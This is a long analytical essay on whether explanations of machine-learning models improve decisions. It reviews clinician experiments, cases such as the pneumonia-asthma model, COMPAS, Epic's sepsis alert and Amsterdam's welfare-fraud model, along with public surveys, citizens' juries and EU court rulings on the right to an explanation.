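Doctors might make better use of explanations than most participants in these experiments because they know more about their cases. When ten clinicians estimated fetal age for Nicolson and colleagues, their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanations. Most of the improvement came from the estimates, and little, if any, from the explanations. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They had no training in judging age from these images by eye, and the researchers were surprised that they didn't defer to the model more often.

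Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often the clinicians relied on the model when it was better than they were, or declined to when it was worse. The rate rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the increase could be due to chance. Individual clinicians reacted very differently. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who said that the explanations helped them did tend to improve, but they could say so only after using them. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust in the model did not. By the end, they were less willing to use such a model in their own practice than at the start.

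*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In the study, 457 US clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in old patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the prediction was based on. Without AI predictions, the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right.

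| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by eleven points. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, and even that difference could be due to chance. A heatmap that highlights something irrelevant to the diagnosis should make a doctor doubt the model, but few doctors seem to have responded that way. This is a serious problem for any hospital that relies on explanations as a safeguard. The result concerns heatmaps, though, and doctors might have found it easier to reject a written explanation such as "the model chose pneumonia because the patient is over 80".

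In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported gains, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. With about two thirds of these studies reporting gains, the review seems much more favourable to explanations than Haag's gain of 0.09.

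Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies whose baseline was no AI at all, so the 23 gains they report include benefits that came from predictions. In one study they list as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The heatmap accounted for 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made after seeing it were wrong. Haag separated comparisons with no AI from comparisons with AI predictions alone.

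The review also tallies studies without averaging their effects, so a one-point gain in a tiny study counts as much as a ten-point gain in a large one. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because they involved few clinicians. In Haag's analysis, the studies with the worst methods showed the largest gains from explanations. Many imaging studies also tested the same clinicians in every condition, which can make it hard to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of practice. Haag excluded such studies, which makes his comparison cleaner but removes designs that many medical researchers use, so his average may describe doctors less well than laypeople.

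The best imaging studies had results close to Haag's. The neurosurgeon study is one of only eight that the review rates as low-risk. In another, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps didn't stop the radiologists from following wrong advice. The review discusses this experiment but doesn't count it because people had made the explanations by hand.

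Ud Din and colleagues still prefer examples and medical concepts to heatmaps as explanations. In one study of 16 readers, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The preference is reasonable, since comparing cases requires a doctor to think rather than glance at a heatmap. But the strongest study they cite for it tested 118 non-experts and compared types of explanation only with one another, so it can't show that any of them is better than a prediction with no explanation. Haag found no reliable advantage for examples.

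In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), Chu, Chen and colleagues gave 22 doctors lung cases with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout affected how long the doctors took, how hard the work felt and how much they trusted the system, but not how often they were right. Every case came with an explanation, so the experiment can't measure whether explanations help. The doctors were also right on 97.5% of cases with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so a better layout could hardly have improved their diagnoses.

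### What a single session leaves out

Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies and report that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, in which participants had no practice and weren't told which answers were right. People can't learn when to distrust a model under those conditions, however good its explanations are. A loan officer, by contrast, may use the same model for years and learn where it goes wrong.

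Berger and colleagues compared studies that told participants the right answers with studies that didn't. They used Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, in which a positive number means that people and AI together did better than either did alone. The result was −0.31 when people received explanations but no right answers, and +0.30 when they received both, though plausible values for the second result ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

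The contrast is large, but none of the 74 studies deliberately varied this feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that people were better at. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was correct, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy over 20 test cases. Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, so an experiment that randomly varies feedback over hundreds of cases would be more informative than another meta-analysis of short experiments.

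A bank would have trouble providing feedback on lending decisions. It learns whether a borrower defaulted only after months or years, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, so explanations could prove more useful in hospitals than in lending because of this difference in feedback rather than the explanations themselves.

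Over long use, officers may also stop reading explanations that all look alike, or lose the skill to judge a file without them. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that followed clinicians over time to look for either problem, and none that measured whether patients did better. Most experiments on reliance also use people with no stake in the work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

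Nearly all of this research measures how well the decision-maker performs, but a loan applicant needs to know whether her file is wrong or what would get her the loan. A list of reasons that doesn't make the loan officer more accurate might help her notice that the bank still lists a debt she paid off last year. Testing this would require a different experiment, in which researchers plant errors in people's files and count how many the applicants find with and without an explanation.

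## What happened with systems in real use

Hospitals, courts and cities use models for years, on records that staff fill in by hand and that reflect how doctors and officials acted in the past. People debating explainability often cite a few of these cases, which don't all support the same side.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces that decision to a single rule.

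The project had also trained a program that learns readable if-then rules, and one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

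Testing on held-out patients could not reveal that rating asthmatics as low-risk was a mistake, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. A model that made this mistake would even have scored better than one that didn't. Its estimates were right for patients who get the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know each patient's risk of dying without it.

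The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma column. They worried more about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might predict a lower risk for them, and nobody would notice before doctors using the model sent pregnant women home. The logistic regression contained the asthma error too, but only in one weight, which the researchers could change by hand.

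Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients, using 46 facts about each. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model roughly matched them. In its curves, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s program had produced no rule about chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* argues that the old networks had probably learned that pattern without anyone knowing. If so, the researchers were right to distrust the networks, but the rules had revealed only some of the problems in the data.

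A different flaw appeared in the curve for heart rate, which was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no recorded rates in that range. Hospital staff had entered a zero for 91% of patients, which meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

Doctors can delete the asthma curve or redraw it, but they can't work out from the records how high it should be, because few of the asthmatics went without intensive care. They spotted the error because it contradicted common medical knowledge, and a false pattern that looked plausible would be harder to catch. For example, the risk curve for age jumps at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, but doctors can't confirm that from the curve.

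Size is another obstacle. The same paper describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each. It was about as accurate as boosted trees (an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 curves and surfaces. Caruana and colleagues presented only the six that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. With so many curves and surfaces, a mistake like the asthma one could go unnoticed.

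### New York's electrical grid

The pneumonia researchers accepted lower measured accuracy for the sake of safety, but Rudin reports that her team made its models more accurate by reading them in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The project used very untidy data: free-text repair tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections.

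The choice of algorithm made little difference. The team gained much more by studying what the models relied on, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were created. They corrected these, built new inputs and retrained the models. The most accurate models they found were short and used meaningful inputs.

This is the clearest reported case of readability improving accuracy, but it is one participant's account, and Rudin doesn't quantify the gain in the article. No second team worked on the same data with a black box and post-hoc explanations. Such explanations can also expose bad data, as LIME did with the word "Posting". Some of the improvement may have come from skilled people spending a long time with the records.

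### COMPAS

Glenn Rodríguez went to prison in New York State at 16 for his part in an armed robbery in which a man died. By July 2016, 26 years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary offence, but the parole board denied him parole, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

A staff member had wrongly answered yes to question 19 on Rodríguez's COMPAS form, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The company that sells COMPAS keeps its weights secret, so Rodríguez couldn't tell whether the error mattered. He pieced together a counterfactual explanation by hand, comparing his form with those of other prisoners, and found one that differed from his only on question 19. Then staff reassessed another man and changed his answer to that question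 from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

With a published formula, he could have done this in minutes. The coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but the prisoner never received a new score, and the board paroled him in January 2017 with the old one. Secrecy made the error hard to prove, but the failure to correct it was administrative and could also have happened with a readable score. The homeowner would be in the same position if her bank gave her an accurate list of reasons but had no procedure for correcting her file. It is also uncertain how much the score contributed to the first refusal, since the later panel released him despite the same score. The New York board was still using an undisclosed version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised it in a *Times Union* article (Fordham Law News, 2023).

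Rudin argues that long questionnaires make such errors more likely. COMPAS collects more than 130 facts, and if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, replies in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess people's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Each input may combine several answers, however. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes company documents in which the score for general re-offending combines two ages with three subscales, which draw on 26 questions. Outsiders can't check which count applies, but at an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 6% for six entries, 25% for 28 and 75% for 137.

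The best-known dispute about COMPAS concerns race. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained scores and arrest records from Broward County, Florida. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found that COMPAS predicted re-offending about equally well for black and white defendants (63% and 59% correct). But it wrongly marked black defendants as likely re-offenders almost twice as often as white ones. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) replied that a given score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Police rearrested 73% of white and 75% of black defendants rated high-risk, and 29% and 35% of those rated low-risk.

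Both findings can be true. Suppose police rearrest 60% of the people a score flags and 30% of the others, whatever their race. If the score flags 70 out of 100 people in one group, 49 people in that group avoid rearrest, 28 of whom were wrongly flagged. If it flags 30 out of 100 in another group, 61 avoid rearrest, and only 12 of them were wrongly flagged. The arithmetic is the same for a readable score, so publishing the formula wouldn't have settled which kind of equality matters.

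Publishing the COMPAS formula would have settled whether it uses race. ProPublica fitted its own simple formula to the scores and found that black defendants scored higher even after allowing for criminal history and sex. ProPublica's formula is in effect a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin and colleagues argue that it was unfaithful because it assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. If the real score rises steeply for the youngest defendants, and black defendants are younger on average, a straight line underestimates their scores and ProPublica's formula attributes the difference to race.

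To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores mostly belong to people with no earlier arrests, so little besides age should affect them. If the company's description were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, each extra year lowered the general score by 0.056 up to age 33 but by only 0.021 after 50. After subtracting this curve, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. They also showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

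Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company can check. After COMPAS's developers objected that the published equation was an informal description, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* asked whether the actual equation contained secret transformations of age. Specialists were still arguing about what the formula was years after courts had begun to rely on it. ProPublica's data, by contrast, were public, so others could correct them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset that inflated the two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the rates of wrong flags.

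Judges who use the score can't inspect it either. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He challenged the use of the score, and the state's supreme court allowed it within limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). They also receive a written warning, which covers the secrecy of the method and the lack of testing in Wisconsin, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. The warning may make judges more cautious, but it doesn't help them find a wrong answer on a defendant's form.

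### The Epic sepsis model

Outsiders can measure the accuracy of a secret model if they have its scores and know the outcomes. Epic, a US company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, so its structure was simple, but Epic kept the details private. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

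*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cutoff examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

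The model's main weakness was that it missed patients. Explanations attached to its alerts would not have revealed this, because the missed patients had no alerts. A published formula might have raised doubts earlier, but measuring how many patients the model missed required counting outcomes. The test covered one hospital system, so the model's accuracy elsewhere may have been better or worse.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

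Amsterdam deliberately chose an interpretable model for Smart Check, a system for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers in the city pick out applications that look suspicious, and investigators can then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to make the first selection, so that it could conduct fewer investigations and target them better.

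Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which shows the effect of each input as a curve that people can read. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender and ethnic background. A council of benefit recipients and advocates examined the plan and objected to several inputs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city then removed age and some other inputs, though the council still wanted the whole project stopped. The council needed only a list of inputs to object to them, and the city could have published that list for a black-box model too.

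Tests on recent applications showed that the first version treated groups differently:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing wrong among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict, but this model was readable. The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with more weight on Western applicants who had problems in their files and on non-Western applicants who had none. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

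In 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than the city had intended, was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. The city stopped the project that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It states that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' assessment is more detailed because it uses counts of right and wrong flags supplied by the city, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. *Researchworthiness*, an official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register last changed in 2025, lists the model as out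 of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing cases.

Part of the failure probably came from the training records. Past investigators had found a problem in more than half of those cases, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A cutoff suited to the training cases would therefore flag too many of the caseworkers' clients. Raising the cutoff could have fixed that, but the difference in rates would not explain why the bias changed direction.

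Nobody found the bias in Amsterdam's model by reading its curves. A curve for assets shows how assets change the score, but not how assets, past benefits and addresses combine among women or Dutch nationals. Finding that out requires counting the wrong flags in each group, whatever kind of model the city uses. The city's openness did help, because it gave journalists the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally release. Amsterdam has since gone back to caseworkers, whose selections it had also found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

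### Who uses explanations at work

In New York and in the pneumonia project, the people who benefited from readable models were the ones building them. This seems typical. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that engineers were the main users of explanations, mostly to find faults in models. Few organisations gave explanations to the people affected by the decisions, who can complain when an explanation looks wrong but, unlike engineers, cannot change the model.

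Health workers often don't receive explanations from AI systems. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the systems they routinely used. They also cite a review of 213 studies of AI in heart medicine, only 11% of which had asked health workers to assess the explanations.

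Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a planned system that warns of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw the same patient's predicted risk, based on seven measurements, explained in three ways. Most preferred a chart of Shapley values, which they found easy to take in. They liked counterfactual explanations, which show changes that would lower the predicted risk, because these suggested possible actions, but such a change isn't necessarily a safe treatment. They found the third explanation, a short rule sufficient for the prediction, too superficial.

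*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) studied psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark that was piloting a model. The model uses patients' questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments, such as those for depression and panic disorder, suits them. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the model, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided when they would rely on it. Charts of the model's uncertainty helped, as did lists of the evidence for and against each treatment, because these resembled their own reasoning.

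The psychologists were willing to use the system for screening before an interview if it flagged any risk of suicide, but not for harder decisions without more detailed information about the patient. They also wanted ongoing reports on its performance. That request is sensible after the Epic case, because an explanation can match a psychologist's reasoning even when the prediction is wrong.

Both studies recorded what clinicians said about a tool but did not measure whether they treated patients better with it. The Danish psychologists worked through invented patient records, and the German system was not yet in use, so neither study could observe whether clinicians would lose trust after months of false alarms.

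### Missing successes and missing comparisons

Published cases are a poor guide to how often readable or black-box models fail. Journalists look into systems that may be harming people. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, for example, describes how press investigations and the data protection authority halted a benefit-fraud model. A model that works without incident for ten years rarely makes the news. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, and a secret model's mistakes may never become public. Researchers tend to write up projects in which their own approach succeeded.

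None of these cases had a control group. Nobody knows how many patients the 1990s networks would have harmed, or whether Rodríguez would have left prison sooner under a published score. Some comparisons would have been easy. Amsterdam could have run a black-box model on the same 1,600 applications without acting on its output, then compared how many real problems each model flagged. Investigators would also have had to check a random sample of the applications that neither model flagged, to estimate how many problems both had missed.

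## Surveys, laws and court rulings on how much explanation is owed

A hospital or bank choosing between an accurate black box and a less accurate but readable model could ask which the public prefers. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies on this question with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, 170 people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an accurate AI be explainable in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. Whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person made no clear difference.

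When people had to choose between explainability and accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the largest of these studies, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was on the accurate side. It was slightly further to that side when the stakes were high, even though people had rated explanation most important in those cases.

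The average answer leaned toward accuracy by only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many people probably leaned the other way. Neither end of the slider describes a realistic choice, since nobody would use an AI that is never right. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made accuracy more attractive.

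An earlier survey, reported in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), found more support for readable models. Participants saw individual predictions and chose between a rule and a black box, knowing the estimated accuracy of each. At least 30% chose the rule even when it was 25% less accurate (60% instead of 80%, for example). Most participants were computer science and business students, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them.

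### Two citizens' juries

Unlike survey participants, who answer in seconds, members of a citizens' jury hear evidence for days before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days questioning experts and debating. They voted on three systems for each of four uses. The first system was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully, the second was as accurate as the experts and explained its decisions partly, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

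| Use | Votes for full explanation, lowest accuracy | Votes for partial explanation, middle accuracy | Votes for no explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors chose accuracy almost unanimously in medicine, where they thought it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. In hiring, most wanted a compromise between accuracy and explanation. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 wanted at least a partial explanation, but only 15 would accept a system less accurate than human experts to get a full one. The jurors who favoured explanation argued that it would help people improve their future prospects and help staff find biases in the system.

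The hiring result is fragile, since Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the compromise. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, so they may not match how real systems perform. This matters most for criminal justice, where a list of three rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. A real court might therefore not have to give up explanation for accuracy, as eight jurors chose to do.

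### Asking people which models they can follow

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues asked people to judge explainability themselves, whereas the juries were told how explainable each system was, and charts of the trade-off, such as DARPA's, assign each kind of model a place in advance. The researchers showed medical students how five kinds of model had reached a prediction and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 7. One group of 100 rated models that detect heart disease from a table of 13 facts about each patient, and another of 101 rated models that detect tumours in brain scans.

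| Model | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

Herm and colleagues describe three groups of ratings rather than a steady fall as accuracy rises. Tree-based models are at the top, models based on weights in the middle and neural networks at the bottom. The students rated linear regression, which charts of the trade-off usually treat as the most explainable, below a random forest of 100 trees. But they did not see all 100 trees, so they were rating a more readable display than the full model would have been.

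The study's linear model was probably a poor choice or badly set up, because it was right only 44% of the time, while answering "no tumour" for every brain scan would have been right 55% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how people rate explanations than of how much accuracy they must give up for them.

In a second survey, 98 people rated post-hoc explanations of the brain-scan network. The median rating rose from 2 with no explanation to 6 with either a heatmap of the areas relevant to the prediction or a set of similar scans with their predictions. A black box with a post-hoc explanation can therefore seem as clear as a decision tree. However, people can't tell by looking at a heatmap whether it accurately shows what the network relied on, and Herm and colleagues did not measure people's understanding or performance.

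Bell and colleagues tested whether people understood readable models better than black boxes. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and each person used one model of each kind. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Participants had to predict the model's output for a new case and identify the input that mattered most to it. On average, they did no better with the readable models than with the black boxes, and they found the readable ones more confusing.

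Many people who saw the decision tree diagram named its first question as the most important input, whether or not it was. In the property domain, people were best at predicting the output of a black box with a chart of Shapley values, but in education they were best at predicting the output of a black box without one.

These results give reason not to assume that a model is understandable because its formula is short, but they don't prove that black boxes are equally understandable. With about 160 answers for each kind of model in each field, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Everyone also saw a list of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, so even the plain black box came with some explanation. The wording of the question about the most important input also confused some people, who answered it only for the single student or house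 in front of them.

Bell and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost by using a readable model depended on the task. The best black box classified only about one percentage point more of the houses correctly than the best readable model. But if tax assessors could inspect only the quarter of houses with the highest scores, 85% of the black box's selections would be correct, compared with 78% of the readable model's.

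### Is acceptance the right aim?

Courts might hope that explanations would make people more willing to accept decisions against them. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest were told neither.

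On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

Whether fewer appeals are a good result depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 60% to 45% for correct and wrong rulings alike. Fifteen more wrong rulings then go unchallenged. A useful explanation would make people less likely to appeal correct rulings and more likely to appeal wrong ones. To test whether explanations do this, the experimenters would have to include rulings with errors that a careful reader could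 find.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer, shows why acceptance is a poor goal for explanations. He needed to know that question 19 had a large effect on his score. A courteous description of how COMPAS works might have increased his trust in it without helping him find the error.

### Proven accuracy or reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not insist on explanations from a diagnostic model if its accuracy is well established. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. Theories about how a treatment works have often been wrong, so a plausible explanation can be less reliable than a good trial.

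But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. Regulators normally approve a drug after trials in which some patients receive it and others don't, whereas developers often test a model only on old records. The pneumonia models passed that kind of test and would still have endangered asthmatics. Epic reported good accuracy for its sepsis model, but an outside test found it much less accurate. London's argument supports using a black box that has been tested in something like a drug trial, and few of the models in this debate have been.

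Nussberger and colleagues also raise the problem that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt". A drug that works for unknown reasons may be dangerous when combined with another. Similarly, a diagnostic model might be reliable alone but cause harm when a second model uses its output to decide who gets a scarce treatment.

The argument is weaker still outside medicine. A bank can't check whether its refusals were correct. It can also profit from a rule that is right on average but wrong about the homeowner, whereas a stroke patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. If the model is right about 83% of applicants, the homeowner can't tell from that figure whether she is among the other 17%. She needs to know why she was refused so that she can show that a debt on her file isn't hers, or that her income has risen.

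The jurors made roughly the same distinction between medicine and other uses. The distinction is imperfect because patients' records also contain errors, and a patient ranked low for a kidney by a model has as much reason to contest the result as someone refused a loan. The need for reasons depends less on the field than on whether the person affected might know something that would change the decision.

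Rudin proposed a rule that would avoid part of this dispute by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model exists that performs equally well. In those cases the rule does not reduce accuracy, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has little reason to oppose it. But those cases are hard to identify. Detecting small differences in performance takes thousands of test cases, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to search hard for a readable alternative.

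Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. Companies that introduce a black box would have to report the accuracy of readable models for the same task, so that buyers and regulators could see how much accuracy the black box adds. An independent team would still have to check that the company had seriously tried to build a readable model. Neither proposal settles what to do when the black box is 2 or 5 points more accurate. Current US and EU credit laws let lenders use black boxes without meeting Rudin's rule, but require them to give reasons.

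### Two rulings on credit scores

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

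SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. A German court saw that she might get no explanation from anyone. If SCHUFA was right, it did not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how it had been calculated.

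The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court in the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow the score, so a bank whose officers often overrule the score could still argue that a person makes its decisions. This distinction may matter little to applicants, because people in the survey by Nussberger and colleagues wanted explanations as much from an AI that advises as from one that decides.

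In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

An expert whom the Austrian court appointed thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) takes a different approach:

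- CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It must be concise and easy to understand, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for withholding it.
- A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.
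- If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see. A national law may not exclude access to trade secrets in general.

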